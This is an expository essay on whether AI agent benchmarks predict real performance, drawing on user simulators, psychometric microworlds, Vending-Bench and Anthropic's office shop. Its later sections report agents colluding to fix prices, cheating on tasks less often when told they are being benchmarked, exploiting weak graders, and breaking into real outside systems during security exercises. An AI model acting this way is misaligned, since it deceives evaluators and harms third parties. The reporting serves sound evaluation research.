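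In a larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer across all 165 tasks, including the airline's. They found that simulated customers create an "easy mode" that raises the agent's success rate above its rate with people. The simulators are too cooperative, give all the necessary information at the start, and quietly try something else when the agent makes a mistake, instead of complaining as a person would.

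To measure realism, Zhou and colleagues averaged six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four of them compare how often people and simulators do certain things, such as using polite words:

agreement = 100 × 2 × smaller frequency ÷ (sum of both frequencies)

If people are polite in 20 per cent of messages and a simulator in 60 per cent, the agreement is 100 × 2 × 20 ÷ 80, or 50. Of the other two scores, one compares the agent's success rates and the other compares customers' ratings of the agent afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the whole index, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

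For an evaluator who cares only about the agent's success rate, the index may be too pessimistic:

| Customer | Whole index | Agreement in style | Error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 92.7 | 87.4 | 8.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 31.5 | 9.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 45.1 | 11.9 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 47.3 | 17.2 points |

When GPT-4o played the customer, the agent succeeded at nearly the right rate, even though GPT-4o writes very little like a person. GPT-5.1 has a more human style, but its error was much larger. An evaluator therefore can't tell from natural-sounding conversations whether a simulated customer produces the right scores.

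The 9.6 points for GPT-4o are also well below the 15.1 that Seshadri and colleagues found with the same simulator. One reason may be that Zhou and colleagues judged a task's difficulty by the agent's average success with all 31 simulators, which reduces the effect of lucky and unlucky runs. The two studies also used different tasks.

Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, because it was older than the benchmark and could not have seen its tasks in training. Its success rates don't show what current agents can do. Both studies provide evidence about the simulators, and each used the same agent throughout. They show that changing the customer changes the agent's score, but a second agent's score might have risen or fallen by the same amount. To find out whether the customer also affects how agents rank, researchers would have to test several current agents with the same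 simulators and the same people.

### New starting states, failing tools and edited worlds

Other benchmarks vary the simulated world itself. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 47 office, shopping and finance tasks with more than 300 tools. A random seed determines the starting state and which tools fail. To send a message, for example, an agent may have to look up the recipient, discover that the contact is blocked, and unblock it first. With another seed, the contact may not be blocked, so a memorised sequence of steps may no longer work.

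The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 26 of the 47 tasks, while three experienced volunteers using the same tools completed 44 on average. Some agents skipped checks because they assumed they knew the state of the system. Others gave up after an error and explained why the task was impossible instead of looking for another way. Newer models may do better, but a test in which every tool works would not reveal either weakness in any model.

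The seeds in ComplexMCP change what the agent finds, while the rules for sending messages or buying shares stay the same. This is like giving the Berlin students a second shirt factory with different stocks and machines. Changing the seed tests whether an agent checks the current state before it acts, but not whether it would notice a changed rule, such as demand responding differently to price.

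Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, went further and changed the rules. They used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations expand, trade and fight. They varied hidden settings, such as the frequency of disasters and the speed of research, across 475 game worlds, and gave some worlds different units, buildings and technologies. In the main test, the models read reports from a game and predicted what would happen next, but did not play. Some predictions covered what would happen after an outside change, such as extra money for one civilisation.

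To find the true effect of a change, Li and colleagues saved the game, made the change and let it continue. They also continued the same game without the change, and with a placebo, an edit that should make little or no difference. They scored the predictions like this:

score = 1 − total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the real effects

If a change really adds 100 and a model predicts 150, its score is 0.5. Predicting no effect gives 0, and predicting 300 gives −1. Nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 in the standard worlds, so they would have scored higher by predicting no effect. Most of them got the direction right more often than chance, but they overestimated the size of the effect, and they changed their forecasts as much after a placebo as after a real change.

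Models that made good general forecasts did not reliably make good predictions about changes, so the two tasks can favour different models. But an agent running a business in the game, unlike one that only predicts it, can overestimate the effect of a price cut, try one, look at the sales and correct itself. The results give a reason to expect trouble when rules change, but they don't measure how much money an agent would lose.

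The business simulations could supply that measurement. Fan and colleagues and Shi and colleagues each tested their agents with a single demand formula, and either team could add a second version with a different elasticity. In the earlier price example, the agent that charges ¥171 leads its rival by 9 per cent of their average profit in one world and trails by 13 per cent in the other, a swing of 22 points. With equal numbers of runs, the standard error of such a swing is:

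standard error = 2 × standard deviation of one run ÷ √(runs per agent in each world)

The results of the best three agents in AutoVend varied by about 11 per cent. For agents that steady, four runs per agent in each world would be enough to make the swing twice its standard error. Agents whose results vary by 20 per cent would need 13 runs each in each world.

The results would be easier to interpret if evaluators also ran a placebo world, in which the products and suppliers have new names but every rule stays the same. If the agents' ranking changed as much after the renaming as after the change in elasticity, the ranking would depend on names or luck, and evaluators could not attribute the new ranking to how customers respond to price.

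## Criterion studies: whether scores predict performance outside the simulation

Suppose one agent gets the best score in a simulated shop, even when the products, the suppliers and the customers' response to price are changed. A company choosing an agent to run a real shop still doesn't know whether this one would do better than the other agents. Finding out requires comparing scores from the simulation with results outside it. Psychologists have done this for several microworlds, using supervisors' ratings, income, job level, training and school grades as outcomes.

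Most of these studies examine incremental validity, which is how much a test improves predictions made from another test, usually one of reasoning. Employers can test reasoning quickly and cheaply, so a long simulation is worth using only if it improves those predictions.

### Supervisors' ratings

Danner and colleagues collected supervisors' ratings of the 158 employees who had run the Tailorshop. Supervisors answered five questions on a six-point scale, such as how good the employee's work was and whether the employee met agreed objectives. The ratings correlated at 0.19 with the number of months in which an employee's simulated company had grown. After the researchers removed what scores on the figure puzzles could account for, the remaining (partial) correlation was 0.22.

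A correlation of 0.22 predicts an individual's rating only weakly. Of two employees who were equally good at the puzzles, the one with the better Tailorshop score would have the better rating about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With only 158 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.36.

Controlling for reasoning usually lowers a correlation like this one, but here the correlation rose slightly because scores on the reasoning puzzles were unrelated to the ratings (−0.03). The lack of a relationship is odd, because *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?* (Murphy, 2017) reviews a long line of research in which general mental ability (the "g" of the title) predicted performance in most jobs, while more specific tests rarely added much. Either the ratings in Heidelberg were poor or a single set of puzzles captured too little of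 people's general ability. In both cases, the 0.22 is weaker evidence than it looks that simulation scores capture something beyond reasoning.

Danner and colleagues also had two Tailorshop scores and two outcomes, which makes four correlations:

| Tailorshop score | Supervisors' ratings | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Months in which the company grew | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Total change in company value | 0.15 | 0.01 |

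Only the correlation of 0.19 is statistically significant. If all four true correlations were zero and the tests were independent, there would be about a 10 per cent chance of at least one result this strong.

A second study makes chance a less likely explanation. In 2001, Kersting predicted police officers' job performance over 20 months from short intelligence scales, two simulations including the Tailorshop, and a test of what the officers had learned about the simulated systems. Funke and colleagues report a partial correlation of 0.29 between Tailorshop performance and supervisors' ratings. According to Süß and Kretzschmar, intelligence alone accounted for 7.3 per cent of the variation in job performance, performance in the simulations for 3.9 per cent, and knowledge of the systems for 3.0 per cent. Intelligence and knowledge jointly accounted for a larger share, which the researchers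 could not attribute to either one separately.

Even a score that predicts ratings can be a bad basis for hiring. In the Heidelberg study, the companies that men ran in the Tailorshop grew in 3.6 of the 11 months that counted, and those that women ran grew in 2.25. Men and women did not differ significantly on the space flight simulation or the puzzles, so the gap seems to come from something specific to the Tailorshop. An employer who used the score would turn away more women, possibly for a reason unrelated to the job.

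### Training, job level and income

Studies of minimal complex systems have mostly compared scores with facts about people's careers. *Testing 21st Century Skills in a Changing Nature of Work* (Mainert, 2017) includes a study of 245 employees of a German car manufacturer, who completed nine MicroDYN tasks and a reasoning test. The outcomes were how much professional training they had received in the past year and their job level, which had three steps: machine operators, craft workers, and a mixed group of technicians, clerks and service staff.

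MicroDYN correlated with training at 0.26 and reasoning correlated with it at 0.24. But the two tests also correlated with each other at 0.68, so they were largely predicting the same thing. The part of MicroDYN that is unrelated to reasoning should correlate with training at:

(0.26 − 0.68 × 0.24) ÷ √(1 − 0.68²) = 0.13

This matches the 0.14 that Mainert reports, apart from rounding. MicroDYN raised the explained variation in training from 6 to 8 per cent. Job level was not significantly related to MicroDYN (0.07) and was weakly related to reasoning (0.18).

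Two percentage points is a normal increase for this kind of research. Mainert cites a 1998 review in which biographical information also added 2 per cent to the prediction of job performance from general mental ability. A bigger problem is that the outcome is ambiguous, because Mainert did not know who had initiated the training. An ambitious employee may ask for a course, but a manager may also send someone who is struggling, in which case more training would be a sign of worse performance.

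*The incremental contribution of complex problem solving skills* covered 671 employees in several countries and found that problem-solving scores explained a further 7 and 3 per cent of the variation in two measures of occupational success. It found no link with job level, which may be because the sample came from one company and contained no managers or professionals. Funke and colleagues had earlier reported no significant relation between performance on minimal systems and the complexity of people's jobs, a conclusion that now looks too negative. However, the researchers in the newer study collected test scores and career data at the same time, so they could not establish the direction of cause. Years in a demanding job may have made people better at solving problems.

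Income is an even harder outcome to interpret. Funke and colleagues cite a coefficient of 0.14 for minimal systems after controlling for reasoning, while the Tailorshop's partial correlation with income was 0.05. Danner and colleagues note that a priest may earn less than a broker but be better at his job. In their sample, supervisors' ratings and income correlated at −0.02. No test could have predicted both well, and a researcher who used only one would have drawn a different conclusion about the Tailorshop.

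### Grades and the invented forest

School grades allow a comparison of different tests on the same people. In the 2015 study that set small systems against the Tailorshop, the researchers had science grades for the students. These are the partial correlations after controlling for reasoning, together with the results for employees:

| Test | People | Outcome | Relation beyond reasoning or intelligence |
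|---|---|---|---|
| Tailorshop | 158 employees | Supervisors' ratings | 0.22 |
| Tailorshop | Police officers | Supervisors' ratings | 0.29 |
| Tailorshop | 158 employees | Income | 0.05 |
| MicroDYN | 245 employees | Training | 0.14 |
| Tailorshop | 339 students | Science grades | 0.12 |
| MicroDYN | 339 students | Science grades | 0.13 |
| MicroFIN | 339 students | Science grades | 0.22 |

None of the three results for grades was significant. MicroFIN had the highest figure with only two tasks, so a test's predictive power evidently does not depend on having many tasks.

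Funke and colleagues conclude that minimal systems are slightly better at predicting science grades and the Tailorshop is slightly better at predicting success at work. The conclusion about grades fits research cited by Mainert, in which problem-solving scores helped predict grades in natural science but not in social science. That makes sense if finding out how a MicroDYN system works is much like doing an experiment. The conclusion about work rests on studies that used different people and different outcomes. The students are the only group in the table who took both kinds of test, and for them the Tailorshop and MicroDYN predicted performance equally well.

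The figures were also calculated differently, since Mainert's 0.14 allows for measurement error in the tests and the Tailorshop's 0.22 does not. If the Tailorshop's reliability is 0.52, as the repeated runs in Heidelberg suggested, the same correction would raise its figure to about 0.3.

Süß and Kretzschmar cite studies in which scores on the forestry simulation FSYS predicted both occupational and educational performance beyond general intelligence. Prior knowledge is unlikely to explain this, since the forests in FSYS are invented. They still don't attribute such results to a separate problem-solving ability. A simulation can improve a prediction because it combines reasoning, learning and persistence in roughly the proportions that a job does, and that may be enough for an employer.

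### Why the correlations are so small

Part of the reason is that the outcomes are unreliable too. The answers to the five questions about each Heidelberg employee had an internal consistency of 0.91, but a supervisor who likes an employee can rate that employee highly on all five. If two supervisors' ratings of the same employees correlated at only 0.5, correcting for this alone would raise the Tailorshop's correlation from 0.19 to 0.19 ÷ √0.5, or 0.27.

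An employer can reasonably correct for errors in supervisors' ratings, because the employer cares about the quality of the work and not about one supervisor's opinion of it. Also correcting for errors in the test would estimate how well a perfectly reliable Tailorshop would predict performance, but the employer has to decide using the actual score.

Selection shrinks correlations further. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but among professional players it is a poor guide to who scores most, because nearly all of them are tall. Psychologists call this range restriction. If people enter a group because of their test scores, the correlation within the group is:

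correlation in the selected group = r × u ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread among all applicants. The effect is large when selection is strict:

| Group | u | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1 | 0.50 |
| Top half by score | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Top tenth by score | 0.41 | 0.23 |

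Although nobody had selected the police officers or the car workers by their microworld scores, employers choose people partly for abilities that also help in microworlds. This has an effect similar to selecting by score, but usually weaker.

Another reason, according to Murphy, is the choice of outcome. Overall job performance combines many things, so a broad test of general ability usually predicts it best. A narrower test is more likely to improve prediction when the outcome is also narrow and there is a good argument for linking the two. Murphy cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Rojon, McDowall and Saunders, in which selection tests predicted specific, well-matched outcomes better than general ones. Here the Brunswik symmetry principle applies to the outcome instead of the intelligence test.

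Because of all these effects, the true correlations are probably stronger than the published ones. This doesn't show that the true correlation is strong in any particular study with a weak result, since a correlation near zero can also mean that the test has nothing to do with the job.

### What to expect of sandbox scores

The sizes of these correlations depend on the people, the jobs and the supervisors, so they can't carry over to agents. The arithmetic and Murphy's point about matching can still apply. From them we can predict that sandbox scores will contain some information about real work, but much less than their precision suggests, and will be most useful where the simulation makes the same demands as the job.

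A benchmark can measure a lead precisely and still be a weak guide to performance outside the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol finished E-Commerce Bench ¥626,000 ahead of Fable 5, which is nearly four times the standard error of the difference and about 1.8 times the standard deviation of the 18 models' averages. Suppose that, across models, these averages correlate at 0.3 with profits in real online shops. GPT-5.6 Sol's expected lead in a real shop would then be 0.3 × 1.8, or 0.54 standard deviations. Because the sandbox score leaves much of the variation in real profits unexplained, the actual difference would vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.3²)), or 1.35 in the same units. If profits follow a bell curve, GPT-5.6 Sol would earn more than Fable 5 about two times in three.

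| Assumed correlation between the sandbox and real shops | Chance that GPT-5.6 Sol also beats Fable 5 in a real shop |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 66% |
| 0.6 | 83% |
| 0.9 | More than 99% |

More runs of the simulated year would hardly change these odds. They would measure GPT-5.6 Sol's lead in the simulation more precisely, but almost all the uncertainty is about how well results in the simulation predict results in the real shop.

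The Tailorshop's highest partial correlation comes from police officers, whose work has little to do with selling shirts. This fits poorly with the last part of the prediction, about resemblance. One explanation is that police work and the simulation share less obvious demands, such as weighing several goals at once. Another is that the studies did not fully control for intelligence. Danner and colleagues measured it with a single type of puzzle, and Süß and Kretzschmar consider a single reasoning task insufficient for this purpose. Kersting's intelligence scales were short and less reliable than the full versions. If the control captures only part of people's intelligence, the partial correlation can still reflect the rest of it instead of anything specific to the simulation.

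A sandbox set in the right kind of business, such as an online shop, does not necessarily test the skills the real job requires. If a company's main difficulty is dealing with angry customers, a simulated shop with no customer conversations may predict an agent's performance at that company no better than programming tasks would.

### Office tasks and benchmark rankings

Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tests whether agents' scores on standard benchmarks carry over to routine office work. The test, called KAMI, has agents organise files, extract facts from long texts, analyse spreadsheets and query databases. A program fills each of its 19 question templates with 30 sets of random values, which makes 570 questions and prevents an agent from recalling an answer. Most of the 35 model configurations attempted all 570 questions eight times.

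Roig found that rankings on standard benchmarks predicted these results poorly. Newer Llama and Qwen models usually beat their predecessors on the standard benchmarks, but did not always do so here. This supports the prediction that a high score is a weaker guide to performance on tasks of another kind.

This support is limited, however. Nearly all the models were ones that anyone can download, many were small, and all are now old. Roig also works for Kamiwaza AI, the company that developed KAMI and hopes to make it a standard. Most importantly, KAMI is itself a test. Its tasks resemble office work, just as Lohhausen resembled the work of a mayor, but nobody has yet compared KAMI scores with the same agents' performance in an actual office. The results therefore concern only agreement between tests.

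### Software development and paid work

Software development offers better outcome measures. In July 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI tools were allowed, although the developers had expected the tools to cut their working time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed that they had cut it by 20 per cent.

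The tools ran mostly on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the best models on programming benchmarks. These benchmarks measure whether an agent can solve a task alone, while the trial measured how much an agent speeds up an expert who already knows the code. An agent can do well on the benchmarks and still be of little help to such an expert.

In February 2026, METR reported on a later trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the estimates unreliable because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. This is a selection effect like range restriction. The tasks on which AI helped most were probably missing most often, so the trial likely understated the benefit.

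METR also examined whether software projects' maintainers would accept code written by AI agents. In a study it reported in March 2026, maintainers of three projects from SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by agents from 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

The maintainers' judgements were also unreliable. When METR had them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each agent's approval rate by this figure, so an agent with a 34 per cent approval rate would score 50 per cent. The adjusted rejection rate for passing code was still half. But the agents could not respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human contributor would, so the review does not show how much of the code would eventually have been useful.

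Two tests of professional work from the autumn of 2025 show how much results depend on the outcome measured. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts from 44 occupations compared work by AI models with work by human professionals, without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of cases. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gave agents 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The best agent delivered work that a client would accept in 2.5 per cent of them.

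The two tests used agents from the same period, so the gap in results comes mostly from the tasks and the standard of judgement. The freelance projects were longer and involved more kinds of files, and a single serious fault could make the whole delivery unacceptable. In 2025, a company's view of these agents would have depended heavily on which report it read. Much stronger agents have appeared since, and neither figure describes what they can do.

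These studies compare how often agents pass a test with how often their work is good enough. A benchmark could overstate every agent's success by half and still rank the agents correctly. The studies don't establish whether agents with higher benchmark scores also do better at work, because each study covers fewer than ten models or doesn't compare models at all.

### Designing a criterion study for agents

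To test the order, evaluators would need results from the same agents in a sandbox and in real work. The number of agents is the main obstacle. These are the numbers needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of a given size:

| Correlation in the data | Agents needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 14 |

With the 18 models in E-Commerce Bench, a correlation of 0.5 would have a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.78, so the test could be nearly useless or very good. The true uncertainty is even greater because several of the models are related.

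Evaluators can partly make up for a shortage of models by measuring the outcome better. The average of five sandbox runs has a reliability of 0.92. Suppose the true correlation between trading skill in the sandbox and in real shops is 0.6, and the profit of one real shop has a reliability of 0.5 because profit depends so much on location and season. The observed correlation would then be 0.6 × √(0.92 × 0.5), or 0.41, and a study would need about 45 agents to detect it. If each agent ran four shops, the reliability of its average profit would rise to 0.8 and the observed correlation to 0.51, so about 28 agents would be enough. That means 112 shops instead of 45, but shops are easier to find than leading AI models. A study of one agent in one real shop, such as Anthropic's Project Vend, can show how an agent fails but can't produce a correlation.

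The choice of agents matters as much as their number. Companies normally deploy only the models that did best on benchmarks, so records from existing deployments cover a narrow range of ability, a problem known as range restriction. The study would have to include some agents with mediocre scores and accept that their shops may lose money. But if it included models from several years, general progress alone would make any sandbox appear to predict real profits. Evaluators should either use models released within a few months of each other or check whether the sandbox predicts anything beyond release date and the average of other benchmarks, just as the psychologists controlled for reasoning.

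The evaluators should also name the outcome before they see any results. A real shop produces many figures, including profit, revenue, refunds, complaints and the number of times a person had to step in. If the scores predict none of ten independent outcomes, there is still about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will show a correlation significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The evaluators should assign agents to shops at random, since a manager who gives the favourite agent the best location would create a correlation unrelated to skill.

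By Murphy's reasoning, the most informative outcomes would be narrow ones that match a part of the sandbox. An agent's bargaining score in E-Commerce Bench should predict the prices it pays real suppliers, and its fraud score should predict how much it loses to dishonest ones. If the bargaining score predicted real purchase prices better than total assets did, evaluators would have evidence that the score measures bargaining. If total assets predicted every outcome as well as the narrower scores did, the sandbox would probably be measuring general strength, and a cheaper test might do the same job.

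Agents have a clear advantage over employees in such a study. A demanding job may improve a person's test score, but a model has the same abilities in the shop as in the sandbox unless its developer changes it. Evaluators can check this by testing the model again afterwards without its notes.

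## Agents observed in real settings, and agents that recognise a test

Testing dozens of agents in dozens of real shops would be expensive, but two companies have tried the same kind of business once in simulation and once in reality. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, published a simulated vending machine business in February 2025. That spring, it and the AI developer Anthropic put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

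### The simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a vending machine, and charges it $2 a day. The agent finds products and wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email, and tells a helper agent to fill the machine, collect the cash and set prices. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about those firms. The customers never write or speak, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold goods at their purchase price.

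Each model had five runs, and one person with no knowledge of the simulation had a single run of five hours.

| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The ranking depends partly on limiting messages instead of simulated days. The person got through 67 days and gained $5.14 a day. o3-mini gained at most $4.73 a day but finished ahead because its runs lasted longer, at least 86 days on average.

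Failures usually began when the agent tried to fill the machine on the morning a delivery was due, but the goods arrived later that day. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead decided that the business had failed, announced its closure, and tried to report the $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. A full memory does not explain these breakdowns. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, and across nine models the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17.

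*Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, it draws on lessons from real deployments and adds difficulties such as delays and suppliers who work against the agent. Gemini 3 Pro overtook Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the benchmark in late 2025. But Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than any model earned at the time.

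In a competitive version, three models ran rival machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure can't be compared directly with the $2,218 from 2025, because the run length and the competition both changed.

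The news aggregator Distill Intelligence reports that Claude Fable 5 had a weak result on Vending-Bench and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs. But the model came second in E-Commerce Bench. This is slight evidence that rankings change from one business simulation to another, though the aggregator gives no scores.

### The shop in the office

The real shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, the company's messaging system.

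Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, it agreed that an employee discount made little sense and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed them within days. It also told customers for a time to pay into an account that did not exist. On 1 April 2025 it claimed to be a person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer.

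Some of these problems could have come up in the first Vending-Bench, but many could not. The table also includes difficulties from the shop's second phase.

| Difficulty in the office shop | In the first Vending-Bench? |
|---|---|
| Choosing stock, setting prices, avoiding bankruptcy | Yes |
| More records than the model can process at once | Yes |
| Customers who bargain for discounts | No, a formula stood in for customers |
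| Requests for unusual goods | No |
| Customers who invent facts to trick the agent | No |
| Reports of theft | No |
| Laws on contracts and wages | No sign of them |

Vending-Bench left out customers like those who talked Claudius into discounts, so a high score on it could not have shown that an agent would resist their persuasion.

The shop's supply side was also partly simulated. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, its staff did the physical work, and the email tool could not send real emails. The money, goods and customers were real.

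### A second phase and more shops

In the second phase, the agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes new tools for tracking customers and browsing the web, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Staff also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

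The model, the tools and the instructions all changed over the same months, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The customers, who were staff, also grew tired of pressing for discounts. An evaluator could separate these causes by running the old model with the new tools, or the new model with the old ones.

One change shows how a narrow measure can mislead, because it would have looked like a success to anyone who counted only discounts. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the discounts. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive also approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused.

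The agents were also easy to fool. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had backed one suggestion. Claudius then confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that a colleague named Mihir had been elected to run the business.

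Other shops followed. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months* describes how the project grew from an office fridge into an AI-run café in 2026. Distill Intelligence reports that two agents, Luna and Mona, work in physical retail, and that Mona has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales. The sales figure doesn't show whether Mona made a profit, and neither outlet gives enough detail to compare the shops with a simulation.

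Claudius's failure with one shop is enough to disprove the general claim that Claude Sonnet 3.7 can be trusted with any small shop, but it is very weak evidence of how often such a shop would fail. If each shop either makes or loses money, one loss in one attempt gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate of 2.5 to 100 per cent. Counting each week as a separate attempt would not help much, because the weeks depend on each other, as the months in the Tailorshop do.

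The shop's customers were also unusual, because Anthropic's staff tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. An agent that loses money to them might still run a shop well in a hospital lobby, and resisting them doesn't show that an agent can serve customers who expect fast service.

### A game for some and real for others

Many of those customers treated a real shop as a game. In a microworld, the person in charge is the one who knows that nothing is real. Knowing that no worker will lose a job if the shirt factory fails could make people try less hard or take risks that they would avoid with their own money.

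The Berlin students and the Heidelberg employees all knew that their factory was simulated, so comparing them can't show how much this knowledge affected their scores. Schoppek and Fischer gave their simulated people different levels of motivation, but assumed its effect rather than measuring it. If knowing it is a game lowers everyone's effort equally, the ranking stays the same. But if some students take the factory seriously and others don't, part of the stable difference in their scores reflects motivation instead of planning. Repeated runs would not reveal this, because the same students might be careless each time.

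An experiment could measure the effect by paying a random half of the participants according to their company's value. Evaluators can't do quite the same with an agent, but they can change the evidence it has about its surroundings.

Agents in business simulations have plenty of clues that they are in a simulation. In one Vending-Bench run, o3-mini wrote that it would "advance the simulation to the next day". It is unknown whether this affected its trading. An agent that regards the money as imaginary might gamble with it, and one that thinks evaluators are reading its emails might avoid a price-fixing deal it would otherwise accept.

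### How often models suspect a test

Test recognition, which AI researchers usually call evaluation awareness, is an agent's judgement that it is or may be in an evaluation. Published figures range from 2 to 96 per cent, largely because the studies measure different things.

Some of the figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before their release. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which identified evaluations correctly 80 per cent of the time but rarely said so. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives the highest figure, for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. The remaining figure is Anthropic's, quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), and comes from tools that read the model's internal states.

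| Model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Said that it was in an evaluation | 2.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs of test recognition, linked to a choice it made | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Identified evaluations correctly | 80% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Considering the possibility of being in such a test is much weaker than believing it, so the 96 per cent does not mean that the model was sure. The figure also does not measure how well the model tells tests from real work, which depends on how often it has the same suspicion in real use.

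Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sessions are tests, and that a model suspects it is being tested in 96 per cent of the tests and 5 per cent of the real sessions. It would be suspicious in 96 tests and 495 real sessions, so only 16 per cent of its suspicions would be right. If it behaved recklessly whenever it suspected a test, it would be dangerous, because most of those sessions would be real.

Opus 4.6's predecessor recognised 72 per cent of evaluations, fewer than Opus 4.6 did, but it said so more often, in 11 per cent of interactions. An evaluator who searched only for such statements would have concluded that test recognition was declining from one model to the next, when it had increased.

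### One added sentence

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) examined whether recognising a test changes how models behave. The models received a task with a tempting shortcut. In one version, the instructions began with an extra sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Share of runs in which the model cheated | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
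|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the sentence, the newer model cheated 23 percentage points less often than the older one, and with it, 46 points less often. An evaluator who tested only with the sentence would have measured twice the improvement.

The experiment was quick and covered a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The sentence may also have worked as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, without changing the model's view of whether the task was real. Replacing it with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would test whether any addition has this effect, and replacing it with one that forbids cheating would show how much a plain instruction achieves.

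Fable 5.2 also exploited unintended flaws in a programming task, which fits the idea that the improvement was partly specific to obvious traps. In peralice's judgement, it overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 does.

### Simulations that turned out to be real

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises built by an outside firm. The task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available.

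Anthropic describes four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026:

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- An internal research model looked for signs that the internet was real, concluded that it was a complete copy, and broke into an outsider's system. It stopped when it realised its mistake.
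- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems that it took for part of the exercise, after trying to abandon the task.

Only the first two models described their surroundings as simulated. The other two misjudged what the exercise allowed. A test of whether an agent can tell a simulation from reality would therefore have missed half the incidents.

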